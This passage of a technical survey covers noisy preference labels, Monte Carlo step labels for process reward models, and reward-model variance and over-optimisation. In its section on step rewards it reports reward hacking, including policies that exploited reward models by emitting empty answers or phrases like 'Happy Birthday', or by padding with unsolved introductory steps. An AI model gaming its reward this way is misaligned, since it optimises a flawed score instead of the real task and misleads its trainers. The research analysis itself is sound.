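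The conservative loss did worse than the plain one under DPO but better with a separate reward model, probably because it shrinks the reward gap between responses. With 40% of the labels flipped, the plain loss is minimized at a gap of 0.41 and the conservative loss at 0.08. In DPO, the gap determines how far the policy moves from its starting point, so the conservative policy hardly moves. A reward model with small gaps can still rank responses correctly.

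The dialogue results are closer to ordinary use, because nobody knows the error rate in that data or whether the errors are random. Robust DPO did best there too, but it also updates the model more strongly on every pair, which might explain part of its advantage, rather than error correction. Li's comparison of 20 variants is a reason to wait for repeated runs before relying on differences of a few points.

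Later methods try to drop the assumption that every pair has the same error rate. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a flip probability for each pair. A pair with a probability of 0.5 has no influence, and one with a higher probability can push the scores in the opposite direction. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also weights pairs individually and proves that it can find flipped labels, but only those beyond a threshold set by how much one annotation can reveal. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) avoids estimating a flip rate but adds a parameter that may need tuning for each task.

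### Replacing labels during training

In reinforcement learning, the policy answers each question many times, and those answers provide evidence about whether the label is right. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*, use this evidence to replace suspect labels, a method they call online label refinement. After a few passes through the data, the method replaces a question's label with the policy's current most common answer if that answer's share has been rising and it has also been the most common answer over the training history.

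The method relies on an early phase in which the policy improves on both correctly and incorrectly labelled questions. Updates from the correct labels teach general skills that carry over to the incorrectly labelled questions. In an experiment with half the labels wrong, the policy's most common answer was correct for about 60% of questions at the end of this phase. Among the questions that met both conditions for replacement, it was correct for more than 90%. Dropping either condition reduced that accuracy by about 20 percentage points.

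Yang and colleagues tested two kinds of wrong label on a 4-billion-parameter model and 800 problems. *Active* labels were wrong answers the model itself produced, so training could reinforce them. *Inactive* labels were strings the model would almost never produce, so every response got the same reward and the model learned nothing from them. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks with half the labels wrong. Before training, the model scored 24.8%.

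| Method | Active wrong labels | Inactive wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 35.5% | 36.1% |
| Label smoothing | 35.1% | 37.9% |
| Keeping only low-loss examples | 18.1% | 36.6% |
| Online label refinement | 41.9% | 44.9% |

Keeping only low-loss examples is a standard way to filter out wrong labels in classification. It fails here because a low loss often means that all the responses to a question got the same reward, so the model learns nothing from that example. Training on the most common answers, without any labels, reached 36.9%, so the noisy labels were still useful.

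Label refinement gained an average of 3.9 points with active wrong labels and 3.6 with inactive ones, across noise levels from 10% to 90%. With 90% active wrong labels, it reached only 25.1%, hardly better than no training, because there were too few correct labels to produce the early improvement.

The method doesn't need error rates, but it assumes that the policy's most common answer is more reliable than the label. This assumption can fail on hard problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which the most common answer was wrong for 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of problems from a harder competition. On such problems, a model can repeat the same mistake more and more consistently, which would meet both of the method's conditions for replacing a label and cause it to replace a correct label with a wrong one.

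## Grading each reasoning step from sampled completions

Checking a final answer shows that a solution failed, but not where. Suppose a model writes a twelve-step solution whose only mistake is in step 9. An outcome reward of 0 discourages every step, including the eight correct ones before the mistake. A process reward model can penalize only step 9.

Step labels are expensive. Lightman and colleagues recruited people to judge each step of many solutions for PRM800K, a 2023 dataset. Much later work replaces the annotators with a statistical estimate, which is unbiased for the quantity it measures, but that quantity is not the correctness of the step.

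### Counting correct endings

The Monte Carlo method labels a step by giving the problem and the solution up to and including that step to a language model called the completer. The completer finishes the solution $K$ times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. The soft label is $c/K$, where $c$ is the number of right answers. The hard label is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 otherwise. Math-Shepherd, an early dataset of this kind, used hard labels, while *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* (2024) trained on soft labels.

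Let $q$ be the completer's true chance of finishing correctly from that point. The soft label is an unbiased estimate of $q$ with standard deviation $\sqrt{q(1-q)/K}$. The hard label is positive with probability $1-(1-q)^K$. A common choice is $K=8$ completions per step.

| True success rate $q$ | Standard deviation of soft label, $K=8$ | Hard label positive, $K=8$ | Hard label positive, $K=32$ |
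|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 15% | 48% |
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 57% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 0.16 | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 99.6% | over 99.9% |

When the true success rate is 0.5, the soft label is off by at least 0.25 29% of the time. The hard label is almost constant at that rate, but at a success rate of 0.1 it is nearly as random as a coin toss. Increasing the number of completions to 32 halves the soft label's standard deviation, but it also changes what the hard label measures. With unlimited completions, the hard label would count a step as correct whenever the completer had any chance of succeeding from it.

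The noise in soft labels does less harm than you might expect from these figures. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so training on a label of 3/8 is the same as training on three successes and five failures, all equally weighted. The reward model therefore learns to predict $q$ and can average out much of the sampling error over similar steps.

Ma, Qi and colleagues (2025) reduce the variance directly in *From Static to Dynamic* by starting with six completions per step and sampling up to 32 where the estimate remains uncertain. They sort the completions into three clusters by length and model confidence to decide when to stop, but the final estimate is still the overall share of successes. With a reward model trained on these soft labels, the language model GLM-4-9B reached 76.2% on MATH-500, higher than with any other process reward model they tried. The method estimates $q$ more accurately,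 but $q$ is still an imperfect measure of correctness.

### Eventual success and correct steps

Suppose a step contains an error that the completer corrects 40% of the time. Its soft label averages 0.4, and its hard label is positive 98% of the time. Compare a correct step in a problem so hard that the completer solves it only 5% of the time. That step's soft label averages 0.05, and its hard label is positive 34% of the time. Both kinds of label tend to rank the wrong step above the correct one, and more completions would not reverse the order.

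Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, compared sampled hard labels with human ones on part of PRM800K. Across seven completers, the sampled labels matched the human labels only 61% to 67% of the time. A larger completer didn't help. A general 32-billion-parameter model reached 63%, while a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model reached 67%. A stronger completer fails less often after a correct step, but it also recovers from wrong ones more often.

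Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, studied these errors on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step, if any. Labels that placed the error too early came mostly from questions the completer rarely solved. When the completer was a strong mathematics model, labels that placed the error too late came mostly from questions it usually solved. Like wrong answer keys, these errors depend on the question, so a correction based on one overall error rate would not remove them.

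### Opposite rankings on best-of-8 and ProcessBench

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on each of three sets of labels: 860,000 solutions labelled by sampling, the same solutions labelled by a 72-billion-parameter language model, and the human labels in PRM800K. The best-of-8 column gives the average accuracy of the selected answers on seven benchmarks. The ProcessBench score is an F1 score, the harmonic mean of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones.

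| Labels | Training samples | Best-of-8 | ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled completions | 860,000 | 65.9 | 40.1 |
| Language model as judge | 860,000 | 65.3 | 46.5 |
| Human | 264,000 | 64.9 | 56.5 |

The two tests rank the labels in opposite orders. Majority voting, which picks the most common of the eight answers and needs no reward model, scored 66.2 and beat all three. A perfect selector would have scored 74.7.

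The best-of-8 ranking is weak evidence because sampled labels led human ones by only one point on average, and about 70% of that lead came from one benchmark, Minerva Math. The gap on ProcessBench is much larger, but which labels do better depends on how hard the problems are. On grade-school problems, the reward model trained on sampled labels was the best of the three, scoring 74.0 against 68.2 for human labels. On Omni-MATH, a set of very hard problems, it scored 19.8 against 44.3 for human labels. The model trained on human labels generalised better to harder problems, even though those labels covered only problems from the MATH dataset.

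Zhang and colleagues attribute the reversal to how best-of-8 is scored. The test checks only the final answer, so a reward model can score worse for correctly rejecting a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty reasoning. ProcessBench contains 259 Omni-MATH solutions with a right answer and a wrong step. A reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's sampled labels located the error in 1.2% of them, compared with 28.2% for one trained on human labels.

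The rule for combining step scores matters too. The comparison multiplied them, which makes sense if each score is the probability that one step is correct. Sampled labels instead estimate the chance of eventual success, so the last score takes the whole solution into account. Suppose one solution has scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.95, and another has 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The first is more likely to be right, but multiplication picks the second because the products are 0.23 and 0.34. Using only the last score in effect turns a process reward model into an outcome reward model. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last score worked better for models trained on sampled labels, and worse for those trained on human or judge labels.

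### Hard labels against soft labels

The soft label is more principled because it is an unbiased estimate of a well-defined quantity. The hard label discards most of the count. In the Qwen team's first test, the model trained on soft labels scored 64.4 on best-of-8 and the one trained on hard labels scored 65.5. Both scored 40.2 on ProcessBench.

Zhang and colleagues then built a set of 3 million samples and kept the 1.5 million for which the language-model judge and the sampled labels agreed on where the first error was. The choice of label made little difference on the full set, but hard labels did much better on both tests when the filtered set was used.

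The filter probably explains much of this. Sampling places an error at the first step from which no completion succeeds, and hard labels follow the same rule, so they match the judge's verdicts in solutions that pass the filter. Soft labels can still differ from those verdicts, because a correct step with two successes out of eight gets a label of 0.25. After filtering, the comparison was therefore between checked verdicts and estimates of future success, rather than between two noisy labels. The difference in loss functions may also have contributed, since the Qwen team described using cross-entropy for hard labels and squared error for soft ones.

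Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reached the opposite conclusion with a method called OmegaPRM. They also used eight completions, and trained on hard and soft labels with the same cross-entropy loss. Their reward model classified 70.1% of steps correctly when trained on soft labels, 63.3% when trained on hard labels, and 64.2% when trained with a Bradley-Terry loss on pairs of alternative steps.

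Several differences could account for the disagreement. Luo and colleagues had no judge to remove false positives, and dropped only the questions that their model always or never solved in 32 attempts. If a wrong step has one lucky success in eight completions, its hard label is 1 but its soft label is 0.125, which is a much smaller error. Their completer was also weaker, solving about 51% of MATH problems compared with about 84% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen completer. A strong completer often reaches the right answer despite a wrong step, so wrong steps get high soft labels too, and soft labels have less of an advantage. This could explain why the Qwen team found a tie before filtering.

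The tests also differed. Luo and colleagues used a small set of steps from MATH problems and don't say who or what labelled them. If the labels came from sampled completions, the test would have favoured a reward model trained to predict success rates. Settling the matter would require changing the completer, the filter and the test one at a time.

OmegaPRM relies on the hard-label rule even though it trains on soft labels. To find the first error in a failed solution, it samples completions from the midpoint. The search moves to the second half if any completion succeeds and to the first half otherwise. For a solution in 16 pieces, this takes about four rounds of sampling instead of 16. The search and the reuse of earlier completions together produced 75 times as many labels for the same computation. But if the first half is correct and the completer succeeds from it 10% of the time, eight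 attempts will all fail 43% of the time, and the search will then look in the wrong half.

*Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that steps with a positive label but very few successes behave like mislabelled wrong steps and harm training. A stricter hard label should exclude some of these lucky successes, but when Zhang and colleagues raised the number of successes required for a positive label, both of their test scores fell. The two findings are compatible, because a higher threshold also labels correct steps in hard problems as wrong. Discarding the doubtful steps avoids mislabelling them.

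### Denoising the labels

Removing doubtful examples worked well for the Qwen team. The agreement filter kept about 40% of the original 860,000 solutions, and training on those did as well on ProcessBench as training on the judge's labels. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on the larger filtered set scored 73.5, above the 61.2 that the judge scores when prompted to find errors, so the sampled labels added something to the judge's verdicts.

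Ding and colleagues avoid the outside judge. They estimate how often the completer solves each question from scratch and call this rate the completer's self-confidence. When self-confidence is high, they add correct solutions directly to the training set as positive examples. For failed solutions to these questions, they label the steps by sampling completions. If the first step with no successful completions is step 7, steps 1 to 4 get a hard label of 1. Steps 5 and 6 get soft labels, because the true error often comes just before the step that sampling identifies.

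The method also divides each soft label by the completer's self-confidence, which is its success rate from the start of the question, and caps the result at 1. If the completer solves the question 60% of the time and succeeds in three of eight completions after a step, the label is $0.375/0.6=0.625$. This partly removes the effect of the completer's ability. Using soft labels for the two steps before the error worked better than using them for no steps or for all steps.

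Xie and colleagues target mistakes that a completion later repairs. A language model reads each successful completion and counts it as a failure if it explicitly corrects the step being graded. They then train a reward model and replace any label that differs from its prediction by more than a threshold, repeating this several times. The ProcessBench score rose from 30.4 with raw labels to 44.3 after the first stage and 57.4 after the second. For the completer they used, the first stage raised agreement with human labels on PRM800K only from 66.5% to 69.3%. Either the errors it removed were unusually harmful, or the small gain on PRM800K doesn't reflect the gain on the training data.

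The table compares the results. Each study ran best-of-8 on its own choice of benchmarks, so the last column gives the difference from majority voting in the same test. All the reward models have 7 billion parameters.

| Training labels | Samples | ProcessBench | Best-of-8 minus majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, tested by Zhang and colleagues | 264,000 | 56.5 | −1.3 |
| Human, tested by Ding and colleagues | 264,000 | 56.5 | +0.6 |
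| Sampled, filtered by a judge | 1,500,000 | 73.5 | +1.4 |
| Sampled, denoised by Ding and colleagues | 197,000 | 59.1 | +1.4 |
| Sampled, denoised by Xie and colleagues | 128,000 | 57.4 | +0.1 |

Denoising therefore makes sampled labels as good as human ones for finding errors, and better when combined with a strong judge. The benefit for choosing answers is much smaller, and the choice of benchmarks and scoring rule can even change whether it is positive or negative, as the two rows for human labels show. The Qwen team's 72-billion-parameter models show a similar pattern. Their process reward model scored 69.3 on best-of-8 and their outcome reward model 68.9, but on ProcessBench the scores were 78.3 and 38.9.

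### Step rewards in reinforcement learning

The case for process supervision came from work on choosing among solutions. Uesato and colleagues compared it with outcome supervision on mathematical word problems in 2022. Lightman and colleagues then reported that human step labels gave better results than outcome supervision on harder problems. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) estimates the gain at about 8%. Using step scores as training rewards is harder, because the policy can learn to exploit errors in the scores.

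DeepSeek's developers classed process reward models as an unsuccessful attempt when they described their reasoning model R1 in 2025. One of their concerns was reward hacking, in which the model being trained exploits flaws in the reward model. R1's results showed that reinforcement learning with a simple check of the final answer could produce strong reasoning instead.

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, note that automated process rewards improved on outcome rewards by only 1% to 2%. They blame the use of success rates as rewards. Suppose a step in one partial solution lowers the chance of success from 60% to 55%, while a step in another raises it from 30% to 50%. Ranking by success rate favours the first step, even though it did harm. They propose rewarding progress, also called the step's advantage, which is the change in the success rate from before the step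 to after it.

Measuring progress with the policy being trained only rescales the expected update. That update already weights each step by the success rate $Q$ after it, and subtracting the success rate $V$ from before the step doesn't change the average. Adding $\alpha(Q-V)$ therefore has the same average effect as multiplying the update by $1+\alpha$. The backward correction for noisy verifiers similarly only rescaled the advantages.

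Setlur and colleagues therefore measure progress with a separate model, the prover. A prover that always succeeds or always fails gives good and bad steps the same score. One option is to use the policy itself as the prover, giving it $K$ attempts and counting any success, which turns a success rate of $q$ into $1-(1-q)^K$. If a step raises $q$ from 0.1 to 0.3, the progress is 0.2 with one attempt, 0.42 with four and 0.03 with 32. The same formula gives the average hard label, so hard labels from eight completions in effect measure the success of a stronger prover.

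Their method credits each step only with its own progress. If a step also received credit for later progress, the total would be the final outcome minus the prover's success rate before that step, so the prover would have no effect on the average update. The method works by accepting a bias towards steps that help the prover.

In tests with models of 2 to 27 billion parameters, reinforcement learning with progress rewards was over 6% more accurate than with an outcome reward model and needed a fifth to a sixth as many samples. For the same computation, a search over individual steps guided by progress was over 8% more accurate than ranking complete solutions. The search result is less clear evidence for the reward, because the search method also differed.

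### Summed credit and the weakest step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) traced the failure of process rewards in training to how reinforcement learning adds them up. The standard method credits each step with its own reward plus all later ones. Their alternative credits a step with the lowest reward from that point on, and gives no credit to steps after the worst one. This matches the common practice of judging a solution by its weakest step.

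Suppose four steps have rewards of 0.9, 0.8, −0.6 and 0.7, so the third is wrong. Ignoring the baseline, summed credit is 1.8, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.7, so the wrong step still gets positive credit. Minimum credit is −0.6 for the first three steps and 0 for the fourth. Summing also rewards a policy for adding steps that score well. In the experiments, the policy learned to write introductory thoughts about a problem without solving it.

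With summed credit, training collapsed by step 25, and by step 80 the average score had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. The reward model was trained on PRM800K's human labels, so errors in Monte Carlo labels can't explain the collapse. The next table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks with minimum credit. Training with both rewards used correct answers for only a tenth of the problems.

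| Training reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.6 | 39.5 | 33.5 |
| Final answer only | 43.8 | 48.3 | 40.6 |
| Steps only | 45.6 | 49.3 | 40.3 |
| Steps and some final answers | 47.6 | 53.3 | 43.3 |

Training with step rewards reached a given accuracy in about 30% of the training steps needed with final-answer rewards. The difference in final accuracy is less clear. The five scores behind the reported average of 49.3 actually average 48.3, the same as for final answers alone. The combined reward's five-point lead on Qwen2.5-Math-7B comes almost entirely from one benchmark, AMC23, and without it the lead is 0.6 points. Cheng and colleagues also report the best saved version of each model, which hides any later collapse.

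In every run with step rewards alone, the policy eventually exploited the reward model. In one run, accuracy fell sharply at step 270 while the process reward kept rising. The policy had learned to answer with an empty response or a phrase such as "Happy Birthday", which the reward model scored highly because its score for each step did not depend on whether anything followed. Checking final answers on a tenth of the problems kept training stable. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) also warns that step rewards can lead to overlong reasoning unless something constrains the whole response.

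### How much data step labels save

Theory gives a mixed answer on whether step labels should be necessary at all. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner that sees only the total reward of each recorded solution. It fits step rewards $\hat r$ by least squares so that they add up to the observed totals. For a policy $\pi$ with true expected reward $J(\pi)$, the error is at most of order

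$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the expected reward under the fitted rewards, $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ is the number of solutions, $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ is the allowed probability of failure. The coverage coefficient $C$ is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes an action in a state and how often that state and action appear together in the data. Learning from step rewards depends on the same kind of coverage, so outcome supervision increases the data needed by only a factor polynomial in $H$.

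Errors in the step rewards that cancel in the recorded solutions also cancel when a new policy joins parts of those solutions at a shared state. If the fitted reward is 0.3 too high for one route to a state, it must be 0.3 too low for every continuation from there in the data, because the totals have to match. Any other route to that state must then also be 0.3 too high, so every combination of these routes and continuations still gets the right total. The fitted rewards only need to lead to a good policy, so they don't have to identify which step was wrong.

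This argument applies only when different routes can lead to the same state. In a language model, the state is usually the whole text so far, so responses that begin differently never reach the same state. Jia and colleagues acknowledge, in discussing DPO, that coverage of states then amounts to coverage of entire responses. If a new policy makes each of 100 successive choices 10% more likely than the old one did, the ratio for the whole response is about 13,800. With a ratio that large, the bound is too weak to show that either kind of supervision is efficient. Because of the factor in $H$, going from 5 steps to 20 also multiplies the number of solutions needed for the same bound by 64. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) extends the analysis to other ways of combining step rewards into an outcome and identifies conditions under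 which learning remains tractable.

Jia and colleagues prove that the advantage function of any policy is a valid step reward, because maximising its sum leads to the same best policy as maximising the true reward. Success rates don't have this property, and the theorem gives a case in which maximising their sum loses at least a third of the largest possible reward. Soft Monte Carlo labels estimate success rates, so even accurate labels can be the wrong rewards to add up.

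*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) finds a clearer advantage for step labels when learning a verifier. Under an assumption it calls chain non-redundancy, outcome labels require about $n/\ln n$ times as many examples as step labels for solutions of $n$ steps. The formula gives a factor of 6.7 at 20 steps, and the measured factor on MATH problems was 4.8. If each example is a whole solution, step labels may not reduce the total labelling work, since a 20-step solution needs up to 20 judgements instead of one. The paper recommends step labels only where developers can verify the assumption.

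Outcome training can also teach a model to check steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a judge that reasons about a solution before predicting whether it succeeds, and is rewarded only for the prediction. If success depends closely on every step being right, the judge can't predict accurately unless its reasoning contains information about the steps. The argument weakens when wrong steps often lead to right answers, which Zhang and colleagues found more often on harder problems.

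## Reward models that predict better and train worse policies

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs in a fixed set of responses that it ranks correctly. But reinforcement learning uses the model to score the policy's own responses, and training depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order. As the policy changes, its responses become less like those the reward model was trained on. A training loss that improves accuracy can therefore leave the policy no better, or make it worse.

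### Reward variance and the speed of learning

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how quickly a policy improves under a given reward model. The analysis centres on *reward variance*, the variance of the scores the reward model gives to the policy's responses to one prompt. Reward variance is unrelated to estimator variance.

Suppose that a policy has one adjustable number $\theta_i$ for each response and produces response $i$ with a probability $\pi_i$ proportional to $e^{\theta_i}$. If $V$ is the average score, then

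$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial\theta_i}=\pi_i\,(r_i-V).$$

When all the likely responses have scores close to $V$, every one of these slopes is small, because the second factor is small for likely responses and the first factor is small for unlikely ones.

The table gives an example with three responses and two reward models, both of which use the range from 0 to 1.

| Response | Probability | True reward | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
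|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.59 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Model 1 ranks every pair correctly. Model 2 puts C above B, so its accuracy is only two thirds, but this mistake involves a response that the policy almost never produces. The reward variance is 0.011 under model 1 and 0.238 under model 2, and the gradient norm is 0.034 and 0.337 respectively. The true reward therefore rises about ten times as fast at first with model 2. It even rises 25% faster than it would if the policy were trained on the true reward itself, because model 2 puts a wider gap between the two likely responses.

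For language models in general, Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the initial reward variance. A variance 1,000 times smaller makes this minimum time ten times longer. For policies like the one in the example, they also prove that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, if the inaccurate model scores one good response far above the rest. In best-of-N sampling, by contrast, a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

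GRPO's normalisation would remove most of the difference in the example. In a group of eight responses, C is absent 92% of the time, and the two reward models then give identical advantages. Multiplying all the scores by a constant is less useful, since it magnifies the noise in the sampled gradient too. Razin and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that such rescaling did not change their results.

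### Experiments with accurate but slow reward models

Their main experiment trained the language model Pythia-2.8B and used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the true reward. They fitted five reward models with the Bradley-Terry loss, varying the share of prompts whose training pairs came from the policy. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. They made a sixth reward model by compressing the true reward's scores without changing their order. All the scores were on a common scale.

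| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of prompts with the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True order, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

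The compressed reward model improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate ones. Across the six reward models, the gain in true reward after one pass through the data had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. For about the first two passes, one of the learned reward models worked better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse.

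There are only six reward models, and the negative correlations for accuracy depend heavily on the artificial one. Among the other five, accuracy on the policy's responses and reward variance give the same ranking, so we can't tell from them which of the two matters. These five do show that accuracy on a standard dataset can mislead. The reward model trained only on UltraFeedback pairs was the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the policy's own responses.

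High reward variance isn't enough either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest benchmark score had the highest reward variance for every policy tested. Training with that model raised the reward it assigned the most, but the true reward did not rise to match. The best reward model also differed from one policy to another.

A similar bound applies to DPO. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a prompt can produce only a small update if the predicted preference probabilities hardly vary between pairs of responses. Training on the 10% of UltraFeedback prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on all of them.

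### Scoring errors that speed up training

One error in the three-response example does almost no harm, but *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that some errors help. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.01, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 0.30, and a bad one has a reward of −1 and a probability of 0.69. The average reward is −0.44. By the formula above, the slope is 0.0144 for the best response and 0.372 for the mediocre one, which therefore rises 26 times as fast. The policy can settle on the mediocre response and take a very long time to leave it. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1, only the best response rises.

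Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long when the best response is rare enough. Their proof assumes that raising the probability of one response teaches the policy nothing about the others. If the mediocre and best responses share features, moving the policy towards one may also move it towards the other.

The same problem can arise when a verifier gives partial credit. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier at the start, the model could learn only that one under partial credit but both under the all-or-nothing reward. When the constraints were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. There were exceptions, including cases where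 partial credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

### Low training error and high regret

A policy that learns quickly may still move towards responses that the reward model overrates. Let $e$ be the learned reward minus the true reward, $D$ the distribution of responses in the reward model's training data, and $w$ the ratio of a response's probability under the new policy $\pi$ to its probability under $D$. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality gives

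$$\big|E_\pi[e]\big|=\big|E_D[w\,e]\big|\le\sqrt{E_D[w^2]}\;\sqrt{E_D[e^2]}.$$

The last factor is the root mean squared error on the training distribution. The factor before it measures how far the policy has moved from that distribution, and *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) describes a coefficient of this kind as amplifying the reward model's error. If the policy produces responses that never occur under $D$, the training error puts no limit on the damage.

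Suppose one response makes up 1 in 10,000 of the training distribution, and the reward model overrates it by 2 but scores everything else correctly. The mean squared error is only 0.0004. If a policy always produces this response, the reward model overestimates its reward by 2, the maximum the bound allows ($100\times0.02$). Keeping the overestimate below 0.1 for such a policy would require a mean squared error below 0.000001.

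Regret here means the true reward lost by training on the learned reward instead of the true one. Without a drift penalty, it is at most the sum of the reward errors for the trained policy and the best policy. Low training error therefore guarantees low regret if the training data cover both policies well. If the data give every response some probability, a small enough training error always guarantees low regret, but the required error shrinks with the probability of the rarest response that a policy might adopt, and language allows an enormous number of rare responses.

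A drift penalty helps by limiting how far the policy can move. With a penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a bad response starts at a probability of 0.01% and scores 1 above all the others. At $\beta=0.2$ its probability rises only to 1.5%, but at $\beta=0.1$ it rises to 69%. The penalty therefore has to be strong relative to the reward model's largest errors, which developers don't know.

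*How to post-train on a surrogate* gives a bound for training with this penalty. The bound depends on how well the data cover a range of policies between the one trained on the learned reward and the one trained on the true reward, and on the variance of the reward error, so an error that is the same for every response does no harm. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) also proves a lower bound on regret for reward models that can't represent the true reward exactly.

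One remedy is to refit the reward model as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives more weight to training pairs that the current policy is more likely to produce. This resembles the propensity weighting that Kang and Schafer tested, so very large weights could make the estimates unstable here too.

### Hidden-state norms and the sum-to-zero penalty

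Over-optimisation begins when the learned score keeps rising but true quality stalls or falls. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, trace part of this problem to the Bradley-Terry loss. A reward model usually computes its score from the network's final hidden state $h$, a vector that represents the prompt and response:

$$r=w\cdot h=\|w\|\,\|h\|\cos\psi,$$

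where $w$ is a vector of learned weights and $\psi$ is the angle between the two vectors. The loss on a correctly ranked pair keeps falling as the score gap widens. In the experiments, the length of $w$ stayed close to 1, so training widened the gap by moving the hidden states further apart or lining up their difference with $w$. The distances between hidden states grew and became more uneven. An unfamiliar response with an unusually long hidden state can then receive an extreme score for no good reason.

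The proposed remedy, batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\lambda\left(\frac{1}{2B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\big(r_{i,\text{chosen}}+r_{i,\text{rejected}}\big)\right)^2,$$

where $B$ is the number of pairs in a batch. Hong and colleagues explain that this restrains extreme scores, but the formula does so only indirectly. Its slope is the same for every score in the batch, and a batch with scores of 10 and −10 incurs no penalty at all. What it directly discourages is a shared shift in the scores, which the Bradley-Terry loss ignores. In practice the hidden-state lengths did become less dispersed, though the reason is less clear than the paper suggests.

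Hong and colleagues trained reward models on UltraFeedback, with ArmoRM as the true reward. They compared the models' rankings with ArmoRM's using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With the plain loss, $\tau$ was 0.705 on new prompts but 0.587 when the responses also came from language models absent from the training data. Models trained with the penalised loss agreed best with ArmoRM on both familiar and unfamiliar data. When the reward models were used to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy, the true reward stalled halfway through training with the plain loss but kept rising with the penalised loss.

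They then applied the penalty to an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the Skywork preference data. The table shows its accuracy on RM-Bench, a benchmark that groups pairs by difficulty.

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8 | 74.0 | 88.4 | 70.1 |
| 0.0001 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 87.4 | 69.9 |
| 0.001 | 52.1 | 73.5 | 85.0 | 70.2 |
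| 0.01 | 55.7 | 72.5 | 81.9 | 70.0 |

The overall score barely changed, because the gain on hard pairs offset the loss on easy ones. But in reinforcement learning with 8-billion-parameter reward models, the penalty cut the length of the policy's answers by 40% and raised its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automated test of chat quality, by 7%. The reward model without the penalty was Skywork's released version, so other differences in training may have contributed.

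Results elsewhere are mixed. *BaseReward* (2025) tested a similar penalty on a reward model for images and text and left it out of the final recipe. *When Distance Distracts* (2025) normalises the Bradley-Terry updates to address a related effect of the distance between hidden states.

### How well benchmarks predict trained policies

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested how well scores on their benchmark predict performance in both uses of a reward model. For best-of-N, they had 113 reward models choose among 16 responses to each prompt on seven tasks, including mathematics, coding and factual questions. The correlation between benchmark score and average task performance was 0.87.

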